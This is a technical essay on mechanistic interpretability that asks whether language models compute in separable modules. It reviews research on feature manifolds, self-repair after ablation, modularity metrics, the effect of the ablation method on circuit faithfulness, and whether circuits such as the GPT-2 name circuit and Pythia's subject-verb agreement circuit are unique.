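In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott compare language models to the weather and the brain, complex systems "characterized by countless weak nonlinear connections". Meteorologists don't trace individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think that researchers should likewise start from high-level patterns of activity instead of neurons and circuits. They also argue that if a paragraph could explain an advanced model's behaviour, the model could probably have been far smaller than the terabytes its weights take up. Much of that size, they argue, is used for unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and a short explanation would leave them out. Finally, they note that models often keep most of their behaviour when whole layers are removed, and take this to suggest that individual components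 reveal little.

The compression argument concerns the length of an explanation, and a modular model can still need a very long one. Describing a million small modules, each with its own exceptions, might take a terabyte. The argument does count against the expectation that a handful of circuits can explain a whole model. Complexity doesn't rule out modules either, since biological networks are complex and often modular. We would also expect a model to tolerate missing layers if several layers did similar jobs or if each made a small adjustment. The premise about weak connections would settle the question if it were established, but Hendrycks and Hiscott do not measure the combined effect of those connections.

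Researchers at DeepMind spent months identifying the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. These components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Either the model used different components for the new format, or the circuit they had found was incomplete from the start. Both are problems for a researcher who reports the circuit as the mechanism, but neither shows that the model has no modules.

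### Features that lie on curves

The arrangement of features in real models often has meaning. In the simplest version of superposition, features overlap only because there are more of them than dimensions, so it shouldn't matter which features are neighbours. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped SAE features with similar directions and rebuilt a model's activations from one group at a time. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay on a circle in calendar order, as did the months. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used these circles to compute which day or month comes a given number of steps after another.

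If the days of the week lie on a circle, moving two days forward is a single rotation. A graph with one node per day represents this rotation as seven separate connections and doesn't show that they are parts of one operation. Critics of feature-based circuits conclude that splitting such a shape into nodes can misdescribe the computation even if every node is easy to interpret.

The most detailed example is Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. (A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or surface.) The model has to count the characters already in the line, compare the count with the usual width and check whether the next word fits. Ten features represent the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and usually two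 are active at a time. The model's average activations for each count from 1 to 150 trace one twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance.

An attention head detects the end of a line by rotating this curve against a similar curve for line width, so that each count matches a slightly larger width. One head is not enough, because its output would be similar with 5 and with 17 characters left. Several heads with different offsets together cover the range. Multiple heads also produce the count together. Five heads in the first layer predict it with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

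Dividing the curve into features can also make a stable mechanism look as if it changes with context. A line with 45 characters activates one pair of count features, and a line with 120 activates another. The attribution graphs for the two prompts would contain different count features, although both lines use the same curve and the same rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces a "complexity tax". They regard the features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing, but the curve is simpler.

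Defenders of the modular view can accept all of this and treat the curve as one part of a module, using a definition from Engels and colleagues. Under that definition, a feature with several dimensions counts as a single feature if no rotation or shift splits it into two that vary independently or two that never occur together. In their version of the superposition hypothesis, a model's activity is a sum of many such features, each in its own small, nearly separate subspace. Applying this definition to the line-breaking graph would merge ten count nodes into one.

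Some evidence suggests that this larger node has a narrow function. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace that holds the character count, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. The attention heads that compute the count are less specialised. Some also respond to the "@@" marker used in listings of code changes, and inserting it into ordinary prose disrupted the model's line-break predictions. A representation can therefore have a clear function even when the components that compute it are also used for other tasks.

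The reply works only if researchers can find the shapes. A character count is easy to vary and measure, but nobody knows what shape to look for in a concept such as sarcasm. Obvious shapes may also be rare. Among about 2,000 groups of features in Mistral 7B, only those for days of the week and months clearly stood out, although two-dimensional plots could easily have missed more complicated shapes.

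### Skills that are hard to cut out

If each skill had its own neurons, deleting the neurons that one skill doesn't use would remove the other skills. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tested this on small networks with an artificial task. The input contained 18 bits in six sets of three, plus six switches that selected sets. The network had to report whether the selected sets contained an odd or even number of ones. It learned to do this for each set alone, for sets 0 to 2 together, and for sets 3 to 5 together. The two combined tasks share no input bits, so the problem divides cleanly in half.

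The networks often didn't divide into separate modules. Their connections were dense, with no obvious structure, and some neurons mattered for both halves of the problem. The researchers removed the neurons that contributed least to the first combined task, taking out as many as they could while brief retraining still restored accuracy on it to 98%. In many of the networks, a similar amount of retraining could then partly restore the second task too, but in others the second task could not be recovered. The difference depended heavily on the random seed, so training on a divisible problem can produce either separate or overlapping solutions.

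Michaud and colleagues then trained the networks further on the first task alone, with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero. The connections became sparse, and no level of pruning could recover the second task any longer. This shows that a network can be reorganised around one skill, but not that the skill had its own part of the network beforehand, because the extra training did not reward performance on the second task.

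Skills can also depend on one another. In a harder version of the task, networks had to combine 16 bits. When the training data included the four component tasks of four bits each, 27 of 40 networks learned the combination, compared with none of 40 when it didn't. The successful networks probably worked out the four smaller answers first and then combined them. The units for a small skill would then belong both to that skill and to the larger one. This is possible if modules can be nested, but not if each unit has to belong to exactly one module.

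Michaud and colleagues found no sign of a separate set of neurons for predicting Python code in the language model Llama-3.2-1B. They removed half the neurons in the MLPs and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions, then retrained the model on Python. Removing the units with the lowest attribution scores did less damage at first than removing units at random. But by the time the model pruned by attribution score had returned to the original loss of about 1.3 nats, the randomly pruned model had reached 1.301.

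This is good evidence against modules made of neurons, which most defenders of the modular view don't expect to find. It is weaker evidence about features. Writing Python is a broad skill, since Python files also contain English comments, names and arithmetic, and retraining can rebuild what pruning destroyed. The targeted pruning also relied on attribution scores whose correlation with the measured effects of ablation (both on a log scale) was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream.

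Michaud and colleagues assume that features are spread across neurons and connect to each other in circuits. They hope that the computation behind any particular task is simpler than the network as a whole. But they also take seriously the possibility that a model's general ability comes from a single unified algorithm, in which case there might be no separate circuits to extract.

### Self-repair after ablation

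When researchers remove an important component, the output often changes less than they expect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers one at a time from a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before. Late MLPs, which normally reduce support for the leading answer, reduced it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost support. If the rest of a model can compensate for a missing part, it is hard to attribute the behaviour to any particular group of components.

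Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's score with the drop in that score when the head was removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original contribution, and they doubted that one mechanism could explain it. Perhaps 30% came from normalisation, which divides the residual vector by its size before the output. Removing a head tends to shrink the vector, so the division magnifies everything that remains, even if no other component compensates for the missing head.

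The rest may come from backups that a researcher can locate. McGrath and colleagues found that most later attention layers barely changed after an ablation, and described the layers as loosely coupled. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for backups in the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, the circuit predicts "Mary". Three heads write the name to the output. Removing them reduces the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both sets does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

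To find such heads, Gong and colleagues calculate for each candidate

(effect of removing it once the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing it while they are present)

A known backup scored higher than another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40%, below chance, so the backups belonged to this circuit in particular. Adding the highest-scoring heads to the circuit cut a measure of its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. The backups can therefore be counted as part of a larger module, although about half of the incompleteness remained.

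Some circuits have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search in four models for circuits that represent whether something is alive. After the researchers removed the circuit they found, the same search turned up no strong, compact backup in any of the four models. The search could have missed a backup spread over a much larger set of connections.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether components take over at all. They studied four models as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers varied the strength λ of their true-or-false signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much later units supported the verdict. The contribution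 of a typical unit followed a straight line:

contribution = a + γλ

Suppose that a is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. The unit normally contributes −1, so it opposes the verdict. When the signal disappears, the unit contributes 0.5 because there is no longer a signal to oppose. It follows the same rule throughout, even though it looks like a backup that has just switched on.

Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these worked against the core neurons in this way while 16 reinforced them. The alignment between the core neurons' weights and a later unit's weights partly predicted the size of that unit's slope, with a rank correlation of 0.73. If this account is right, self-repair doesn't require a change of route, and a researcher could find the responsible connections in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues tested one main task at a single token, and chose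 units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. But seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

If the module includes the permanent counterweights, it still grows well beyond the one or two neurons at its core, and if it leaves them out, dozens of working connections cross its boundary. Nearly half of the effect on the verdict also comes from outside the core neurons, and the experiment doesn't show whether it comes from a few more strong units or from thousands of weak ones.

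## How to tell a module from an artefact of measurement

Whether a few core neurons and dozens of counterweights form one module depends on how many connections we allow to cross a module's boundary. Network scientists use modularity to evaluate the division of a whole graph into groups, and conductance to evaluate a single group.

### Modularity and conductance

Let m be the number of connections in the graph. For each group, let L be the number of connections inside it and D the total number of connection ends that its units have. A connection inside the group adds two to D, and one that leaves the group adds one. The modularity of the division is

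Q = Σ over groups of [L/m − (D/2m)²]

The first term is the share of all connections that lie inside the group. The second is the share expected there by chance. If we paired up all 2m ends at random, each end of a connection would belong to the group with probability D/2m, and both ends would belong to it with probability (D/2m)². A division no better than chance scores about 0, and a division into k groups can't score above 1 − 1/k. In a weighted graph, total weights replace the counts. Virtual weights can be negative, but the formula only works with non-negative weights, so a researcher has to convert them first, for example by taking absolute values.

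Conductance is the share of a group's connection ends that belong to connections crossing its boundary.

Take eight features in two groups of four, with every pair inside a group connected. Each group then has six internal connections. If one bridge joins the groups, m is 13 and each group has 13 connection ends, so

Q = 2 × [6/13 − (13/26)²] = 0.42

One of each group's 13 ends crosses the boundary, which gives a conductance of 0.08. More bridges lower Q and raise the conductance:

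| Bridges | Q | Conductance of each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| 16 (all possible) | −0.07 | 0.57 |

Q and conductance can disagree about a large graph. Suppose 1,000 features all connect to one another, and the two features in each of ten other pairs connect only to each other. Q is almost zero because the large group contains nearly all the connections, but each pair has a conductance of zero. A low Q for a whole model therefore doesn't rule out a few well-separated modules.

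### High scores from random graphs

Q corrects for chance only if the researcher fixes the groups beforehand. In practice, an algorithm searches for the division with the highest Q, and any sparse random graph has uneven patches that it can pick out as groups. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo showed by simulation and calculation that this alone gives random graphs scores above zero. In *Modularity and random graphs*, McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) report that if every unit in a large random graph has three connections, the best division almost always scores between 0.667 and 0.79. That is higher than the score for the two clean groups in the example above, although the random graph was generated without any groups.

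The best modularity score (Q) for a random graph is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of connections per feature, so pruning connections raises it. In a large random graph, the best Q is below 0.1 if every feature has 400 connections and at least about 0.5 if every feature has only four. A researcher who discards 99% of the connections in a graph with no structure, then searches for groups, could report strong modularity that came entirely from the pruning. Comparing the result with randomly chosen groups wouldn't reveal the mistake, because random groups score slightly below zero on average in any graph.

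Pruning can also leave real groups intact. *Weight Thresholding on Complex Networks* (Yan, Jeub and colleagues, 2018) found that real weighted networks keep their group structure even after losing most of their connections. *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks* (Cantwell, Liu and colleagues, 2019) kept only the largest values in simple correlated data and found hubs and many triangles, but no group structure. Researchers can account for the effects of pruning by pruning the random comparison graph in the same way. This is harder for attribution graphs because they are pruned by influence on one output, which favours features that lead to the same answer, whatever their other connections.

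Different searches can also return different groups. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) showed in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* that a graph typically has an exponential number of distinct divisions with nearly the highest score. One check is to repeat the search from different random starting points. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) did this ten times for the attention heads of GPT-2, and the divisions' average agreement with the first one was 0.84, where 1 means identical and 0 means chance. Even a stable division may not reflect real modules, since that study's modularity score (Q) of 0.283 is about what we would expect from a random graph with as many links per head (about 11).

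### Groups that are too small, too large or overlapping

Maximising Q favours groups of a certain size. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that the division with the highest Q never splits a connected part of a graph that is cut off from the rest and has fewer than √(2m) connections, where m is the number of connections in the whole graph. For a graph with a million connections, the limit is about 1,414. Two fully connected groups of 38 features, joined only to each other and by a single connection, have 1,407 connections in total, so the method would report them as one module. Without that single connection it would report two, although the highest Q would hardly change.

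Many researchers add a resolution parameter γ, which multiplies the chance term:

L/m − γ(D/2m)²

A higher γ produces smaller groups. Shilov and colleagues search for groups of neurons with a related score that has a similar parameter. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) shows that maximizing modularity tends both to merge small groups and to split large ones, and that no value of γ is likely to avoid both errors. A language model probably has circuits of very different sizes, so a result at one value of γ is weak evidence about circuits that would appear at another. A group that appears over a wide range of γ is more credible. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) treats these limits as reasons to interpret Q carefully, not to abandon it.

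Standard methods also put each feature in exactly one group, which hides modules that share members. Suppose that ten features handle only verb agreement, ten handle only pronouns and ten serve both, such as the feature for plural nouns. Each circuit has 20 features, all connected to one another. Every connection lies inside at least one of the two circuits, yet the best division into separate groups has a Q of only about 0.13, because it splits the shared features between the two groups and cuts 125 of the 335 connections. A researcher who looked only at Q might conclude that the computation was diffuse. Methods that allow overlap avoid this error, but they make it easier to fit groups to any graph, so their results need a comparison with chance just as much.

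### What to compare the groups with

A null model is a randomised version of the graph that keeps the properties that could make groups appear even without modules. The researcher runs the same pruning and the same search for groups on many randomised versions, then reports how much more strongly the real graph divides into groups than they do.

The simplest null model reconnects features at random while preserving each feature's number of connections. This accounts for hubs, such as features that are active on almost every prompt, but not for the order of layers. Suppose a model has 24 layers of equal size, and each feature connects at random to a large share of the features in the next layer. If a researcher cuts the model into four blocks of six layers, only three of the 23 gaps between layers fall on a boundary, and the modularity score Q is about 0.62. Random reconnection across the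 whole model would destroy the layers and give a far lower Q, so the blocks would look like real modules even though they perform no distinct jobs. To prevent this, the randomised graph should also preserve the number of connections between each pair of layers.

A third option is to shuffle the existing weights within each layer. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) does this for image classifiers, because a few very large weights can create clusters by themselves. An earlier study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), scored each network by adding up the conductances of its groups. The pruned networks often had clearer groups than all 320 shuffled versions, but the trained networks were still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". A network can therefore be more clustered than every shuffled version and still have no groups that are only sparsely connected to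 the rest. A study of modularity should report both the difference from chance and the conductance.

None of these null models tests whether the features themselves come from training. That test requires an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. In some of these versions, the random values in each weight matrix were drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained values. They then sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature and used it to judge which tokens activated the feature.

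In many settings, features from random models scored about as well for ease of explanation as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scores fell close to chance in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. A random network evidently preserves enough of the text's structure to yield features that are easy to explain. In the trained models, however, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, while features in random models mostly remained active on only one or a few.

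Interpretable groups of features could result from words occurring together in text. French words do, so features for individual French words would be active in the same documents even in an untrained network, and a co-activation graph might well contain a "French" group. The group is evidence that the model learned a module only if it is stronger than the groups in an untrained network with its own newly trained SAE.

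### Groups that share a role

Features can belong together without connecting to each other. Suppose ten features in layer 5 detect different French words, and all of them connect to the same ten features in layer 8, which promote French endings. The ten detectors do the same job, but features in the same layer can't connect to one another. L is therefore zero, and every connection crosses the group's boundary, so conductance is 1, the worst possible value. The detectors form a role group, a set of units with similar inputs and outputs.

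A search for dense groups might correctly put all 20 features into one module, but it would miss the two steps inside it. If the graph contains only these 20 features, no division of it has a positive Q. McDiarmid and Skerman note that the same is true of any graph whose units divide into sets, with every possible connection between the sets and none within them.

To find role groups, a researcher compares features' lists of connections instead of counting the connections between them. Two features with nearly the same inputs and outputs belong to the same group, even if they aren't connected to each other. Statistical models called block models group features this way across the whole graph by estimating how likely each group is to connect to each other group. The supernodes that analysts draw by hand are also role groups.

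Grouping features by role makes a circuit easier to read, but it is not evidence for modules. In a diffuse model, 500 features could share one role and send connections to every part of the network, so they would form a natural group with no sparse boundary. A module can also contain features that each have a different role.

### Testing a group by intervention

A graph shows which features could affect one another, and interventions show which effects matter to the output. To test necessity, a researcher ablates the group and leaves the rest of the model intact. To test sufficiency, the researcher keeps the group and ablates everything else. Researchers call the result of the second test faithfulness and often calculate it as

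faithfulness = (preference for the right answer with only the circuit intact) ÷ (preference in the full model) × 100%

If the full model scores the right name 3.0 higher than the wrong one and the circuit alone scores it 2.6 higher, the circuit's faithfulness is 2.6/3.0, or 87%.

A group can pass one of these tests and fail the other. It may be sufficient but not necessary if another part of the model can do the same job. If the output needs two groups at once, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. A group that passes both tests still may not be a module, because neither test measures how separate it is from the rest of the model. For example, a feature that marks the beginning of the text might be necessary for hundreds of behaviours. Researchers also need to check that removing the group leaves other behaviours unharmed.

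The most direct way to test a boundary is to change what lies outside it. The researcher holds the main inputs to a group of features fixed, replaces the rest of the model's activity with activity from unrelated text, and measures how much the group's output changes. The output should hardly change if the group is a module, but it should shift if thousands of weak outside connections matter together, even when none has a noticeable effect alone. The test needs more than one replacement, because the output might stay the same by chance. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a stricter standard under which a circuit must stay faithful across a whole range of values outside it.

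### The result depends on the ablation

Zero ablation and mean ablation can give different results for the same circuit. A third method, resample ablation, replaces each unit's activity with its activity on a similar prompt that has a different answer. Like mean ablation, it preserves whatever the prompts have in common.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John. The circuit's discoverers reported a faithfulness of 87%. They had defined the circuit by its connections but tested it by ablating whole components. When Miller and colleagues switched between components and connections, between mean and resample ablation, and between selected tokens and all tokens, some scores rose above 100% and others fell below zero.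 A score above 100% means that the circuit alone gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does, so the ablated parts were reducing that lead. In the version of the test that best matched the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%.

Miller and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem using a tiny transformer whose weights come directly from a written program, so its correct circuit is known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of x's so far. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy from another prompt, so the connection appears unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and makes the connection appear essential. Earlier work had defined the "correct" circuit using zero ablation but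 searched for it using resample ablation, and three automatic methods had failed to recover it. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three recovered it perfectly.

Under zero ablation, the IOI circuit has to include the components that recognise that a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit can leave those components out. Both versions are valid. A module's boundary can therefore depend on the comparison prompts, and a narrow set of prompts will make the circuit look smaller and more self-contained. Researchers who claim that a group of components is a module of the model should show that its boundary holds under several reasonable kinds of ablation.

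### How known circuits perform

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's performance is statistically unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test compares the effect of removing each connection from the circuit with the effect of removing a randomly added one.

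Two circuits in transformers compiled from programs passed all three tests, but none of the four circuits from trained models did. Two of those four came from very small transformers. The one for continuing repeated text passed independence and minimality, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The other two, from GPT-2 small, were for IOI and for choosing a later year than one in the prompt, and they failed every test. After Shi and colleagues removed the IOI circuit, the rest of the model still contained some information about the task. They could also remove about 20% of the connections within the IOI circuit, and about 50% of those within the year circuit, without loss.

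The circuits were far from arbitrary, though, since the two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a random circuit fails if it lacks even one vital connection. If a task needs 20 particular connections, a random 90% of the network contains all of them only about 12% of the time. The necessity results also depended on the ablation method. When ablation replaced the original activity with activity from altered prompts, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This strange result disappeared with zero ablation.

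In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separate three sources of disagreement: drawing a new sample of prompts, rewording the prompts, and differences in faithfulness between individual prompts. They greatly reduce the effect of resampling with a better discovery method. They consider the differences between individual prompts mostly harmless, because the most extreme scores often come from how faithfulness is defined. For example, a score expressed as a percentage of the full model's preference can become enormous when that preference is close to zero, and Miller and colleagues did see scores of tens of thousands of percent. Rewording is the more serious problem for modules. Wu and colleagues find that different templates tend to activate different circuits, and they doubt that one comprehensive circuit for a task is easy to find.

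The more faithful of two circuits also isn't always the better one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), the circuit with higher faithfulness sometimes behaved worse on new prompts, even when both circuits came from the same method and were the same size. Changing the ablation could change which circuit looked better.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the agreed tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether explanations were identifiable in networks small enough to test exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. It contained 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. On average, each circuit had 536 valid interpretations as a sequence of logic gates.

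Méloux and colleagues found that the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Some of these explanations are trivial variations, because adding a useless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. But choosing only the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation. The number of explanations fell as the researchers trained a network on more tasks, up to four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model has far more tasks to learn but also far more neurons, so these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger there. The researchers add that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control the model.

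Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each produced the right name every time with the rest of the model set to zero. The researchers argue that superposition makes this unavoidable. If an output is the sum of many small contributions, a huge number of subsets will have nearly the same total. With 30 contributions of 0.1 and a threshold of 1, any ten are enough, and there are about 30 million ways to choose ten.

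This shows that a minimal circuit may be an arbitrary sample from a larger set. The larger set could still have a boundary, because all 30 contributions could come from one module. Whether it does depends on where the alternative circuits lie. If they all fall within one group that has few outside connections, the modular view can still hold, with larger modules. In GPT-2, the alternative circuits were spread differently across the layers and overlapped about as little as chance would predict, which favours the diffuse view. But Chen and colleagues studied attention heads and whole MLPs, which can each serve many features.

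Their search also required little of a circuit beyond ranking the right name above the wrong one. When they used another discovery method and required the circuit to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair of circuits shared 34% of their connections, up from 6%. Twenty circuits found with the overlap penalty had only 11 connections in common, but those 11 alone chose the right name more than 90% of the time. The researchers reduced this core to three connections that were 87% accurate. Removing any one of the three from the full model barely changed its accuracy, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. They found good circuits without the core only when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks.

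*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) attributes such differences mostly to the search for circuits. The researchers extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five Pythia models, using rare words for some and common words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests can detect real specialisation, because they found two different circuits in small transformers trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The researchers did not test individual features, so specialisation at that level remains possible.

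Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This can make the circuit look more self-contained than it is. In one study, it raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit that works only with the extra connections depends on paths that cross its supposed boundary.

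### What each view predicts

In this table, "diffuse" means that no small group has a sparse boundary.

| Test | Modular view predicts | Diffuse view predicts | Evidence against the modular view | Evidence against the diffuse view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q against random graphs with the same connection counts, layers and pruning | Far above all of them | Close to them | No excess at any resolution, even with overlapping groups | A large excess that doesn't depend on pruning |
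| Conductance | Low for groups that produce a behaviour | High for every small group | Most of the weight crosses every boundary tried | Small groups keep nearly all their weight inside |
| Same analysis of an untrained network | Much weaker groups | Similar groups | Equally strong groups | Strong groups that appear only after training |
| New prompts and new searches | The same groups return | The groups change | Little agreement beyond chance | Close agreement across methods |
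| Necessity | Removing a group and its backups harms its own behaviour only | Slight harm to many behaviours | Unrelated behaviours suffer as much | Severe harm to one behaviour and almost none to others |
| Sufficiency | A small group preserves the behaviour under several ablations | Performance returns gradually as more units are kept | Small groups pass only under one kind of ablation | A small group passes under all of them, on new prompts |
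| Changing activity outside the group | The group's output barely changes | Many weak effects add up to a large change | Large changes with the main inputs held fixed | Almost no change over a wide range of outside activity |
| Alternative circuits | They lie within one bounded group | They are scattered across the model | Equally faithful circuits with no common boundary | Independent searches lead back to one bounded group |

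## Circuits found for a single behaviour

A search for the units that matter most to one behaviour returns a group of units whether or not the model has modules. The group is evidence for a module to the extent that it is small, preserves the behaviour and does not depend on the rest of the model.

### Subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B choose between singular and plural verbs. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", the model's preference m is log P(are) − log P(is). A feature's effect is the change in m when the feature takes its value from the plural sentence while the model reads the singular one. The researchers estimate it as

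effect ≈ (activation on the plural sentence − activation on the singular sentence) × gradient of m

A feature that is equally active on both sentences scores zero, so the circuit covers only the choice of verb form once the model expects a verb.

The researchers scored each edge by the effect that one feature has on m directly through another, leaving out routes that pass through other features on the way. They then tested each circuit on new sentences, with every unit outside it set to its average:

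faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) ÷ (m with the full model − m with nothing)

Here "nothing" means that every unit is at its average.

The behaviour appears to involve far fewer features than neurons. On average across four sentence types, about 100 feature nodes were enough to preserve more than half of Pythia's preference, and about 500 were enough for Gemma. When the nodes were neurons instead, preserving half took around 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma.

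Marks and colleagues also measured completeness by removing the circuit and scoring the rest of the model. Removing only a few features eliminated the model's preference for the right verb. This suggests that agreement has no strong backup outside the circuit, whereas in the GPT-2 circuit for names, backup heads made up for most of the loss. The researchers did not check whether removing these features also damages other behaviours, such as pronoun choice.

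### What the small circuits leave out

The test of faithfulness covered only the last two thirds of each circuit, because early features tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuit. The scores therefore provide little evidence about whether the early part of the circuit is isolated from the rest of the model.

The circuits also depend on the SAE's error nodes, each of which might contain the combined effect of many faint features. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely limited how faithful the circuits could be at any size, while removing those for attention layers and MLPs did less harm. But removing a few features while keeping every error node eliminated the preference. The features are therefore necessary for agreement, but not sufficient without the error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

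The dispute about weak connections is hardest to settle for this remainder, because removing the error nodes has the same effect whichever view is right. Defenders of the modular view can argue that a better dictionary would turn the errors into a few more features of the same circuit, while defenders of the diffuse view can argue that they contain thousands of small contributions that no sparse dictionary will ever list.

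The circuits small enough for the researchers to read in full were much less faithful than the larger ones. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have", where a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, they chose a threshold that kept the number of nodes manageable. The Pythia circuit had 86 nodes and the Gemma circuit 223. Both had a faithfulness of 0.21, which means they accounted for about a fifth of the model's preference for the correct verb form.

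The diagrams do make sense as mechanisms. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verb forms in general. Others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, which lets the model carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. Gemma also has features that track the number of the main noun and stay active until its phrase ends. A path through the model can be readable even when the rest of the model contributes a lot.

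### Removing one signal and keeping another

Another experiment in the study comes closer to testing whether features can be removed without side effects. Marks and colleagues trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, and the classifiers relied on it heavily. The researchers traced a circuit for the Pythia classifier, examined all 67 features in it and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession.

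They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Its accuracy at identifying the profession rose from 62% to 89%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance. Removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing. Removing 55 neurons, chosen with labels that the feature method never used, left agreement with gender at 73%.

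In Gemma, removing 43 of 46 features also brought accuracy on gender close to chance, but accuracy on profession reached only 76%. It rose to 95% after the researchers retrained the final classifying layer, so the information about profession had survived in a form that the original layer couldn't fully use. These results show that the model represents gender and profession separately enough for a researcher to remove one and keep the other. The same earlier features could still supply both, so the results don't show that separate circuits compute them.

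### A failed replication on five prompts

David Udell and collaborators, writing on the forum LessWrong, applied the same method to GPT-2 small and concluded that it did not explain the model's predictions. They required the feature with the largest effect on the output to make sense as a cause of the predicted token, since a circuit that ends in an irrelevant feature explains little. They tried five prompts:

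| Prompt | Most likely next token | What the top feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Computer code |

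The team counted two successes, for the parenthesis and for "question". Even in these, the features further back were mostly unclear, and the same feature for casual exclamations appeared in both. Removing features with a clear meaning had sensible effects, but the edges between features didn't explain how the model reached its answer.

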